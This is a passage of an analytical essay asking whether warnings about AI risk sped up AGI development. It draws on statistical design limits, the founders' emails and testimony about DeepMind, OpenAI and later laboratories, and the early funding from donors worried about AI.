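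The central assumption is that the old trend would have continued. For the pause letter this means the trend after ChatGPT, because 2022 is a poor guide to what 2023 would have looked like without the letter. With quarterly data, only the first quarter of 2023 falls between ChatGPT and the letter, and one point cannot establish a trend. GPT-4 is a second problem because it came out in the same quarter as the letter. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a paper on learning losses during the COVID-19 school closures, extends the equation to two events by giving each its own change of level and slope. Here the indicators for the two events would be identical in every row of the data, so the regression could estimate only their joint effect, however many quarters a researcher collected. Weekly data would separate the release and the letter by one or two observations, which might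 be enough to fit a line but not to tell a trend from noise.

*Effectiveness of brief interventions* reproduces a checklist for studies of this kind from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The first question is "Was the intervention independent of other changes?" None of the warnings of spring 2023 met this condition.

Comparing AI funding with funding in another field can help with some confounders. If interest rates fall and money flows into every kind of start-up, biotechnology funding will rise too, and subtracting its change from the change in AI funding removes the common part. But ChatGPT raised interest in AI far more than in biotechnology, so the comparison doesn't remove the effect of AI releases. The ideal control would be an AI industry that had the same releases but received no warnings.

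Researchers can also mislead themselves by choosing the shape of the effect after looking at the data. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand whether to expect a jump, a change of slope or a delayed response. With funding, several delays are plausible, because a reader of the pause letter might invest one quarter later or five quarters later. Someone who runs independent tests for five delays, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, has a 23 percent chance of finding at least one effect that isn't there. In practice the tests for neighbouring quarters overlap, so the chance would be somewhat lower.

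### How large a jump would stand out

Suppose quarterly AI funding varies around its average with a standard deviation of 30 percent, because a few huge deals happen to close in one quarter instead of another. A researcher compares the average of the four quarters before a warning with the average of the four after it. If the quarters are independent, the standard error of the difference is

30% × √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 21%

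By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 42 percent here. A true effect of that size would reach significance only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true effect as above it. To reach significance four times in five, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 60 percent. This comparison would usually miss a warning that raised AI funding by a quarter, even though an effect of that size would be very important.

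The calculation assumes that she already knows the standard deviation. If she has to estimate it from the same eight quarters, the required jump is closer to 70 percent. If she knows it and uses eight quarters on each side, the required jump falls to about 42 percent, but many other events in AI could shift the average over those four years.

Autocorrelation makes this worse. Neighbouring periods resemble each other when, for example, one good quarter for fundraising leads to another, and four correlated quarters hold less information than four independent ones. If half of each quarter's departure from the average carries over into the next, the standard error rises from 21 to 27 percent, and the smallest jump she could reliably detect rises from 60 to about 76 percent.

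Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, tested the full regression on 10,000 artificial series for each combination of conditions. Estimates from series of 10 periods were consistently unreliable, and eight quarters is even shorter. With 20 periods and an autocorrelation of 0.5, the level had to jump by three times the standard deviation of the random shocks for the regression to detect it four times in five. For funding as erratic as in this example, that means a jump of nearly 80 percent. Even with five years of quarterly data, the regression does no better than the simple comparison of eight quarters, partly because it must also estimate two slopes.

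Failing to find an effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none. If the researcher estimates a 10 percent rise, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 32 percent to a rise of about 52 percent. A significant result can also mislead. If the true effect is a 15 percent rise, an estimated rise must exceed 42 percent to be statistically significant, so any significant rise she reports will be at least 2.8 times the true one.

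The surge in generative AI funding that Swoboda and colleagues report is large enough to show up in almost any test. It is harder to decide how much of the surge, if any, to attribute to warnings.

### Four questions

A finding about warnings and investment can be weighed with four questions.

1. Is the timing right? The warning has to reach the person before she decides, and the gap has to suit the decision. Google's purchase of DeepMind fails at once as an effect of *Superintelligence*, which came out later. A funding round announced three days after a letter probably fails too, since the parties would have been negotiating well before it.

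2. What is the comparison? "Funding rose after the letter" compares the period after the letter with the period before it, when GPT-4 was also missing. A better comparison sets the letter beside other releases that came without a warning, or people who heard a warning beside similar people who didn't. Random assignment, as in an experiment, is best of all, though the participants are rarely choosing what to do with a billion dollars.

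3. How large is the effect? The answer needs a unit, such as dollars, months or people, and a range of uncertainty. It should also say whether the money was new or early. One founder whom a book converted may matter more than a 10 percent rise in searches.

4. Is there a trace of the cause in the actors' own words or records? A founder's email from the time, a fund's investment memo or a minister's briefing paper can show that a particular warning entered a particular decision, which no funding total can. Records from before the outcome are worth more than later interviews, because people tidy up their motives, and an AI executive may find it flattering to remember that concern for humanity made him start the company. Silence is harder to interpret. Investors seldom publish their reasons, but if hundreds of them had really moved money because of the pause letter, some of their memos and letters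 to clients should mention it.

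## What the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and later laboratories have said

Few people founded the leading AGI laboratories, so their own accounts cover most of the cases. Some accounts date from when the laboratories were founded, mainly emails that Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public. Others are recollections from years later, and several founders testified under oath in 2026. Nearly all the early evidence concerns OpenAI. The founders of DeepMind, which is five years older, have left a much thinner record of why they started it.

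### DeepMind

The most useful early source on DeepMind is an email interview with its co-founder Shane Legg, published on LessWrong in 2011, about a year after the company began. Legg already had ties to the AI-risk community. His 2008 doctoral thesis was titled *Machine Super Intelligence*, and he had won a $10,000 Canadian prize named after Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In the interview he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered disease a close second. Asked how likely human extinction was within about a year of human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

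The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before they build it. Legg described a chicken-and-egg problem: nobody agreed on how human-level AI would work, so he thought any abstract analysis of its dangers would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. One reader objected that researchers can study a design and check that it is safe without trying to build it. Legg didn't mention his own company in this answer, but someone who holds his view has a reason to build AGI even while fearing it.

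He also came close to stating the awareness hypothesis. He thought awareness of AI risk was too low but said raising it could be a "double edged sword". By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, he said, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race, though he did not mention small start-ups like his own.

If Legg's memory is right, his interest in AGI predates all of the well-known warnings. In 2011 he put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, and he later told TIME that he had first made this forecast more than two decades before the interview. He also recalled bringing up AGI and its risks with people to see how they reacted. Many found the subject "completely bonkers", but talking about risk helped him find the people he was looking for, who were comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art.

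Hassabis met Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, at the 2010 Singularity Summit. According to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, Yudkowsky hosted this annual conference and Thiel funded it. According to a machine-written abstract, a weak source, of the journalist Keach Hagey's article *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel. According to the same abstract, Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the singularity, the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, and only later came to fear it. Anyone he inspired in the early years may therefore have been responding more to his enthusiasm than to his warnings.

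Thiel's reasons for investing had little to do with danger, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. He was comfortable with the investment in 2010 partly because so few people believed in it. By late 2012 he declined to invest more, because the company had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre for 2012. If it is accurate, publicity for AGI, including warnings, made DeepMind less attractive to the investor whom the AI-risk community had found for it.

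Mallaby's history portrays Hassabis as a scientist who wants to understand reality better than Newton and Einstein did. He also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy commander in a science fiction novel who plays the decisive part in a war between two intelligent species. Mallaby writes that Hassabis never belonged to the singularity crowd but shared its assumption that a single team had the best chance of making AI safe. He imagined an elite group of scientists working in a secluded research centre. Concern about safety seems to have shaped the kind of laboratory he wanted, but his scientific ambition alone would probably have made him want one.

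When DeepMind ran short of money, Hassabis sold it to Google, mainly because Google could promise enough computing power. He had turned down a higher offer from Facebook because Mark Zuckerberg didn't think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

### The founding of OpenAI

Altman published warnings about AI before he helped to start OpenAI. In his 2015 essay *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was a more certain danger, but unlikely to kill every human. The essay explained why people should be afraid, and a second part covered what they should do about it.

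In June 2015 Sam Altman was head of Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups. He told a conference that month that AI would probably end the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that he went on to say that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had just invested in a company doing such research. The remark about great companies was presumably half a joke, but it describes investing in AI despite having heard the warning.

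In an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Sam Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with many of the fifty or so best researchers, a non-profit to hold the technology for the world, and pay similar to a start-up's. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

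This email is the closest thing on record to direct evidence that a warning influenced a decision. Altman starts from the premise of the warnings, that advanced AI may need to be stopped, and argues for a new laboratory because he believes nobody can stop it. He gives no argument for that belief. He was also trying to persuade Musk, a rich man who feared AI and disliked Google's position in it, so he had good reason to mention both. The email is good evidence of what Altman thought would persuade Musk, and somewhat weaker evidence of what had persuaded Altman himself.

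A month later Altman proposed that the laboratory's mission should be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement". In the part of the email printed in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he also discussed a letter on regulation. He wanted to release it once the laboratory was under way, as the thoughts of someone already doing the work, because he suspected that more people would support it then. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The two men were thus planning the laboratory and a public statement about AI's dangers together. Altman thought the laboratory would make the statement more persuasive, whereas the awareness hypothesis assumes that public warnings increase interest in building AGI.

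Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been out for less than a year. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, Musk and Altman had both read it, and both met Bostrom at least once in 2015. But Musk feared AI before the book came out. According to the review of Mallaby's history, he tried to buy DeepMind early in 2014, months before the book was published, allegedly to safeguard the company for humanity. DeepMind chose Google instead. Musk may have helped bring about the sale by bragging to Google's co-founder Larry Page about his own investment in DeepMind.

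Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where they heard about DeepMind's plans. They later set up a competitor. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis thought they had used what they heard to double-cross him. He had hoped that the people most worried about AI would keep the best developers together in one group.

### What the emails show about the rivalry

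After OpenAI launched in December 2015, Musk's emails returned repeatedly to Google and DeepMind. In February 2016 he guessed that within two or three years DeepMind's yearly chance of building "a deep mind" would pass 10 percent, and a few days later he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought that if DeepMind won, its philosophy of one mind ruling the world would be very bad news. In another email, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), he argued that only Tesla could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even then the chance of becoming a counterweight was small. By July 2017 he was also worried about China. He forwarded his colleagues a newspaper story about Beijing's AI plans and suggested that it might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, agreed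 and sketched a path from non-profit laboratory to company to government project.

Fear of AI would not have produced this list of rivals unless Musk had also believed that AGI was feasible within years and that whoever built it would hold enormous power. Bostrom and others made this case in their warnings, but DeepMind's progress, which Musk had followed as an investor, also supported both points.

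OpenAI's founders also used their concern for humanity to recruit. Musk insisted on rewriting the opening of the launch announcement because, he told Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In his draft, he admitted that the pay was lower than others would offer. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his staff large counter-offers. He told Musk that people felt great and were saying DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side, but the next day he raised everyone's salary by $100,000. The founders' stated concern for humanity may have let OpenAI hire researchers for less than Google or Facebook would have paid, but apparently it wasn't enough alone.

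OpenAI's founders held some of their public reasons less firmly in private. When OpenAI began, Musk told an interviewer "we want AI to be widespread". Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* quotes him and compares this with mailing every household instructions for building an atomic bomb so that no country can monopolise them. In January 2016 Hassabis sent Musk a link to the essay and warned that open-sourcing AI (publishing the code for anyone to use) would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger to the world, as Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows. Sutskever replied to his colleagues that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built. He said it was "totally OK" not to share the science, even though sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment, and Musk answered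 "Yup".

The emails are also limited as evidence, because the public has mostly seen those that the two sides of a lawsuit chose to release. OpenAI published its selection to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company. An email about someone's private doubts, or about a book that changed his mind, would not have helped either side's case.

### Altman's tweet about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, more than seven years after OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In his opinion, Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few took AGI seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) prints the whole message.

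People who believe the awareness hypothesis often cite the tweet, and chief executives rarely credit a critic with their company's existence. The tweet's claim about DeepMind fits the accounts of how Hassabis met Thiel. Its claim about OpenAI is harder to check, since Altman didn't mention Yudkowsky in his proposals to Musk in May and June 2015 and gave Google as the reason for acting. Yudkowsky wrote in December 2022 that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met. Any influence probably came through his writing or through intermediaries, which would leave little trace in Altman's emails.

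Yudkowsky had spent years trying to prevent what Altman was building, so Altman's tweet thanking him for speeding it up could be a compliment, a joke at his expense, or both. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) refers to Altman's view that Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize, which may have been equally ironic. Altman also had something to gain, because if the leading critic of AGI did most to bring it about, the critics share the blame for anything that goes wrong. The tweet still deserves some weight, because Altman is the person best placed to know and he usually credits his own team. But it is short, teasing and written after the events, and it names no essay, date or conversation.

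### Musk's testimony and the trial

Musk sued OpenAI, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken their promise to run it as a charity, and in April 2026 he was the first witness at the trial in federal court in Oakland, California. He told the jury that he had "extreme concerns" about AI, which could make everyone prosperous but "could also kill us all". Gold, Delouya and Maruf report in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* that he testified that Page had helped inspire OpenAI by caring too little about safety. He said Page had called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of AI. Musk wanted OpenAI to be an open-source non-profit, as a "counterpoint" to Google, a closed company run for profit. AP reported that he also said Google then had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent".

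Musk's emails from 2015 and 2016, written long before his lawsuit, support the part of his account about Google. The reports of his testimony give only Musk's word for the conversation with Page, although Mallaby's history also records Musk's strong reaction to Page's view. Musk had a reason to stress his public spirit, since he was suing as a donor who had paid for a charity. Mint quotes him as saying, "I could have started it as a for-profit, and I chose not to".

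OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, gave the jury a different motive. He said that Musk "never cared about AI safety" and cared instead about being on top. Brockman testified that Musk had sought sole control of the company, and that he, Brockman, had always put its mission first. While the jury was out, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described. None of this proves that his fear was insincere, since someone who thinks that AGI will decide the future, and trusts nobody else with it, would also want control.

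The court never ruled on who was telling the truth. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had brought his claims too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it two days later. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (roughly, "The AI lawsuit of the century, to be continued"), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the verdict form required the jurors to stop once they found the claims out of time, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. Musk has said he will appeal. Other claims, mostly about competition between AI companies, are still pending.

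In July 2026 Musk told the editor of *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's dominance. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that he now thinks this helped speed up the race he had hoped to slow. He cited the later split that produced Anthropic as one effect he hadn't foreseen. MyJoyOnline quoted him as saying that "it just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI" and that one could be sad about it "or join the club".

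Musk helped found OpenAI, and his admission reflects badly on him, which makes it more believable. It also suits him as the owner of an AI company, because if every approach speeds up AI, founding xAI did no particular harm. He was also describing the effect of a laboratory, which doesn't show how much a warning contributed to its founding.

### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

The founders of the later laboratories already worked in the industry or had funded part of it, so they could hardly have learned from a public warning that AGI might be possible. The reasons they give for starting their own laboratories mostly concern the earlier ones.

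Anthropic has publicly described its strategy as a bet that powerful AI is coming anyway, so safety-focused laboratories should be among the leaders. Musk said in July 2026 that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they had lost trust in Altman's leadership, and he described Amodei as a principled person who really worries about AI's future. Musk's account is second-hand, and he was suing Altman, but it is compatible with Anthropic's own explanation.

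Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and was launching xAI by July. Hagy (2023), writing that month, observed that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and that this was why each was racing to build a superintelligence that would respect human interests. The letter can't have persuaded Musk of a danger he had discussed for almost a decade. At most, its failure to stop anyone strengthened his belief that he might as well compete. xAI also announced a scientific purpose of understanding the true nature of the universe.

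After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said the company would have a single product, a safe superintelligence, and that its structure would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. This implicitly criticized laboratories that sell chatbots while doing research. Any founder raising money in 2024 also had a commercial reason to offer investors something that OpenAI and Google did not.

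OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind under Google, Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and Musk and Sutskever started companies after falling out with OpenAI's leadership. The danger of AGI gave each of these quarrels higher stakes than an ordinary business dispute. However, the original warnings probably don't account for all of the companies, because personal rivalry and a booming market would explain some departures even without any fear of AGI.

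### How much weight the testimony can bear

Founder testimony leaves out everyone who heard the warnings and decided against building AGI. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten people would have started laboratories without any warnings. The warnings dissuade six of them and lead four other people to start laboratories. There are now eight laboratories instead of ten, but half of the founders will truthfully say that a warning inspired them. An interviewer who spoke to all eight would probably conclude that warnings had increased the number of laboratories.

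Nobody has collected testimony from people who heard the warnings and did not go on to build AI. They have no company whose origins they need to explain, and some may not remember making a decision at all. Researchers could look for them among students who read *Superintelligence* and chose safety work, or among investors who declined to back an early laboratory. They would also need to ask people who never heard the argument, for comparison. Even a perfect survey of founders would not show what share of the people who heard a warning became builders.

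Founders who say a warning inspired them also can't show what they would have done without it. Altman might have started OpenAI anyway because Google was ahead, and Google might have been ahead even if Bostrom had written nothing. The other motives on record are strong. In 2016 Brockman told Musk that Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's researchers around $1.25 million a year. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google's own AI group had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train these systems, when OpenAI had 600. Google and Facebook were spending heavily on the underlying technology before the famous warnings of 2023, and both had products that it could improve.

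Progress in deep learning, the method behind current AI, was itself a reason to try to build AGI. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that the previous five years had shown the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks to be "right all along", and that they had only needed modern hardware. He thought that if OpenAI could raise enough money, it had a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI would be created. His confidence came from experiments, which could have led a researcher who had never worried about extinction to the same conclusion.

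Curiosity can also keep people working on AI despite their fears. According to Mallaby's history, Hinton once told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hinton didn't found any of these laboratories, but his example shows how someone can accept a warning and carry on for reasons it doesn't address. A founder with the same motive might prefer to talk about saving humanity, because that is more persuasive in court and when recruiting.

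The case that warnings influenced founders is strongest where independent evidence supports a founder's account. According to several accounts, Hassabis met DeepMind's first investor through Yudkowsky's conference, though these accounts probably draw on some of the same interviews. In a 2015 essay and emails from the same year, Altman connected the danger of AI with the decision to build it, before he had much to defend. These records make it likely that fear of AI affected who started DeepMind and OpenAI, when, and in what form. They are much weaker evidence that AGI research as a whole would otherwise have been slower.

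The clearest account of acceleration in Mallaby's book is of ChatGPT's release, which he says OpenAI rushed somewhat because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar system. Once ChatGPT became popular, he writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled", and five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. His reviewer is unconvinced, and argues that Altman and Musk started one for reasons unrelated to China, and that rival nations have cooperated over nuclear weapons. If the reviewer is right, the founders' choices mattered a great deal. But the hurried release came seven years after OpenAI's founding, and a company that had never heard of existential risk could have made the same decision to beat a competitor to market.

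## Money that came from people worried about AI

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, doubted that AI was dangerous until March 2009, when he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco's airport. The conversation persuaded him, and he later became an early investor in DeepMind and a member of its board. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) describes this sequence, an unusually direct link between a warning and an investment in an AI laboratory. But the warning was a private conversation, five years before *Superintelligence* and fourteen before the pause letter.

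Tallinn told Semafor that his strategy was "to displace money that doesn't care". A lab would take somebody's money anyway, so it might as well come from a person who would press the lab to be careful. This works only if his money replaces money from investors who don't care; if they invest as well, the lab has more to spend.

### The payments

The table lists the main early payments to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic from people worried about AI or from their circle. Thiel apparently wasn't worried himself, but he met DeepMind's founder through the AI-risk community.

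| Date | Donor or investor | Recipient | Sum | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Peter Thiel | DeepMind | Unconfirmed | Comfortable with it partly because few others believed in it |
| Between 2010 and 2014 | Jaan Tallinn | DeepMind | Unconfirmed | To displace money from investors who don't care about safety |
| From December 2015 | Elon Musk | OpenAI | About $38 million in donations | To create a counterbalance to Google |
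| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years, as a grant | A board seat and a part in safety and governance |
| May 2021 | Tallinn (lead investor), Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and others | Anthropic | $124 million for the whole round | Tallinn wanted a safety-focused laboratory to exist |
| October 2021 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, under Sam Bankman-Fried | Anthropic | $500 million | None in Anthropic's announcement |

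Open Philanthropy was a grant-making organisation funded mainly by Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It published the size and terms of its grant at the time (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Anthropic (2021) announced the first-round total and the investors' names but not how much each put in, so the amount Tallinn invested is unknown. For FTX, Protos' *Anthropic gamble could save FTX customers from total ruin* cites a filing by the exchange's bankruptcy estate showing that the estate held 44,539,240 Anthropic shares bought at $11.2261 each, or almost exactly $500 million in total.

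The reported size of Musk's contribution to OpenAI has shrunk over time. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, OpenAI said at its launch that he had committed to eventually giving as much as $1 billion, and in 2023 he claimed to have given $100 million. An Associated Press report of the trial, carried by PBS News (2026), put the sum at about $38 million, and Musk used the same number on the witness stand. He had reason to give the largest figure he could defend, so $38 million is probably not too low.

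### How much of the laboratories' funding this was

Musk and Open Philanthropy together gave OpenAI $68 million. The Associated Press describes the early OpenAI as "primarily funded by Musk", which suggests that the two supplied about half or more of its early donations. Their share of OpenAI's funding to date is tiny. The company announced a $40 billion round in March 2025 and, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* (2026), closed a $122 billion round in March 2026. The $68 million is about 0.04 percent of those two rounds combined.

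How much of Anthropic's early money came from people worried about AI depends on whether Bankman-Fried counts as one of them. Anthropic raised $704 million in its first two rounds, and FTX supplied 71 percent of it. Bankman-Fried led the second round, which raised $580 million. He was a prominent effective altruist, and most accounts count him among the worried investors, but the announcement doesn't mention his motives. Without him, the worried investors' share is at most 29 percent, and it is lower if some of the remaining investors, such as Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had ordinary commercial reasons.

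Anthropic's early rounds were also small compared with its later ones. Between March 2025 and May 2026 it raised $3.5 billion, $13 billion, $30 billion and $65 billion, or $111.5 billion in all. Its first two rounds ever make up about 0.6 percent of its funding on this count. The true share is lower, because the count leaves out the money that Google and Amazon invested from 2023 onwards.

Nobody can do the same calculation for DeepMind because the amounts Thiel and Tallinn invested are unconfirmed. In any case, DeepMind stopped depending on such investors when Google bought it in 2014, and Google has paid for its research since.

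### Whether other investors were waiting

A laboratory needs money for its first researchers before it can produce the results that attract larger investments. Suppose a donor gives $40 million, and the laboratory uses it to reach a result that lets it raise $1 billion (the figures are invented). If nobody else would have given the $40 million, the donor is responsible for the billion as well. If there was a 90 percent chance that someone else would have given it, her expected contribution to the later funding drops to $100 million, which is still two and a half times her gift. The effect on total AI investment is much smaller if the later investors would otherwise have put their billion into a rival laboratory.

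Few other investors were ready to fund DeepMind in 2010, so Thiel's and Tallinn's money probably mattered a great deal at the start. By early 2014, Google and Facebook were both trying to buy the company.

The evidence on how much OpenAI depended on money from people worried about AI is mixed. Musk and his fellow founders decided that they needed a for-profit company to attract talent and raise large sums, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), so donations from worried people were not going to be enough. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, then invested $50 million, more than Musk gave in total, at a valuation of $1 billion. Khosla told Fortune (2026) that this was twice as large as any initial investment he had made in 40 years, and that he sent his own investors a letter of apology, admitting "how foolhardy this looks". He may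 be exaggerating how foolish the investment seemed, since it turned out so well, and he was taking Altman's side against Musk when he told the story. If he is roughly right, though, ordinary investors would have been even harder to find in 2015, before OpenAI had any results.

Open Philanthropy's grant was easier to replace. Its staff wrote that they were comfortable with the grant's size because OpenAI had significant other sources of revenue, and that the case for the grant rested more on the partnership than on the money. The grant was $10 million a year, enough to pay about eight researchers the salary that, according to Brockman, Facebook had offered one OpenAI employee in 2016.

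Anthropic's founders were in a much stronger position in 2021, since several of them had worked on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Tallinn has since argued that they could easily have raised the first round from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better price, but preferred backers who cared about safety because they wanted to limit the influence of the profit motive at the beginning. This is plausible, but an investor blamed for speeding up AI would also want to believe it.

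The $500 million from FTX would have been harder to replace. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) gives Anthropic's valuation at the time as $3.4 billion. In February 2023, after ChatGPT had shown what chatbots could do, Google invested $300 million for a stake of about a tenth, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*, implying a valuation of roughly $3 billion. Google apparently valued Anthropic no more highly than FTX had sixteen months earlier, in 2021, so it is doubtful that another investor would have offered half a billion dollars on similar terms before ChatGPT. Anthropic had only about 40 staff when it announced the round, and said that it would spend the money on large-scale experimental infrastructure. It wanted the infrastructure to study the safety of large models, which required building them.

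### Buying influence

Several of these donors wanted a say in how the laboratories behaved, Open Philanthropy most explicitly. It expected a few organisations working directly on transformative AI to shape both safety research and policy, named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two best examples, and wanted to be closely involved with one of them. In return for the grant, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility with another director for overseeing safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend.

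OpenAI had originally asked only for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger general grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, later Anthropic's president. The people judging whether the partnership would make AI safer therefore had close professional and personal ties to people the grant would help pay.

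Musk got less influence than he wanted. The other founders refused to give him control of the planned for-profit company because, Altman testified, they thought no single person should control AGI. Musk left the board in 2018. At the trial, his lawyers argued that his gifts had bound OpenAI to remain a charity. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy denied the gifts came with "specific strings attached". The court did not rule on that question.

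Tallinn declined a seat on Anthropic's board and argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who had moved to Open Philanthropy. FTX's shares carried no votes, so its half-billion-dollar investment gave it no formal influence. After the exchange collapsed, its estate arranged to sell most of the stake for $884 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The largest buyer was a company tied to the Abu Dhabi government, followed by the trading firm Jane Street. Within about two and a half years, most of the largest early investment by anyone worried about AI had passed to investors looking for a return.

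An investor's influence is hard to measure because it consists partly of things a laboratory chose not to do. Tallinn said that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited to address safety concerns. If so, the delay supports his approach, although nobody has shown that it was due more to his investment than to the founders' own views.

### What the same donors gave to safety work

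The worried donors have also paid for much of the research on making AI safe. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, more than the $192 million that Musk, Open Philanthropy and all of Anthropic's first-round investors together put into the laboratories.

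Some of these commitments cover several years, such as a three-year grant of $68 million to the research group Epoch AI, so the amounts are larger than what grantees spend in any one year. Not all of the money is Moskovitz and Tuna's. Berger (2026) wrote in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* that donors other than their foundation had supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that the organisation directed to all its causes in 2025.

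Tallinn reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) that his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024. Two years of giving at that rate would roughly match the $100 million or so he had invested in more than 100 start-ups of all kinds by 2023. In 2025 he funded a round in which advisers recommended $34.33 million in grants, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. About $9.7 million of this depended on grantees finding other donors to match it.

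That round included policy organisations, among them $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute. It also included several of the groups behind the famous warnings:

- $2.0 million for the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*
- $1.6 million for MIRI, whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*
- about $1.1 million for the Center for AI Safety and its lobbying arm

Together these make up about a seventh of the total. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has funded both warnings about AI and a laboratory that builds it.

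In total, the donors have given more to safety work than to AI laboratories, but the money for AI laboratories came first. In 2017 Open Philanthropy expected readers to be surprised that its OpenAI grant was so much larger than its grants to other groups working on AI risk. If early money had more effect, safety spending in 2026 doesn't offset it dollar for dollar. Safety grants may also help companies sell their products, since customers prefer a model that does what they ask and doesn't insult them.

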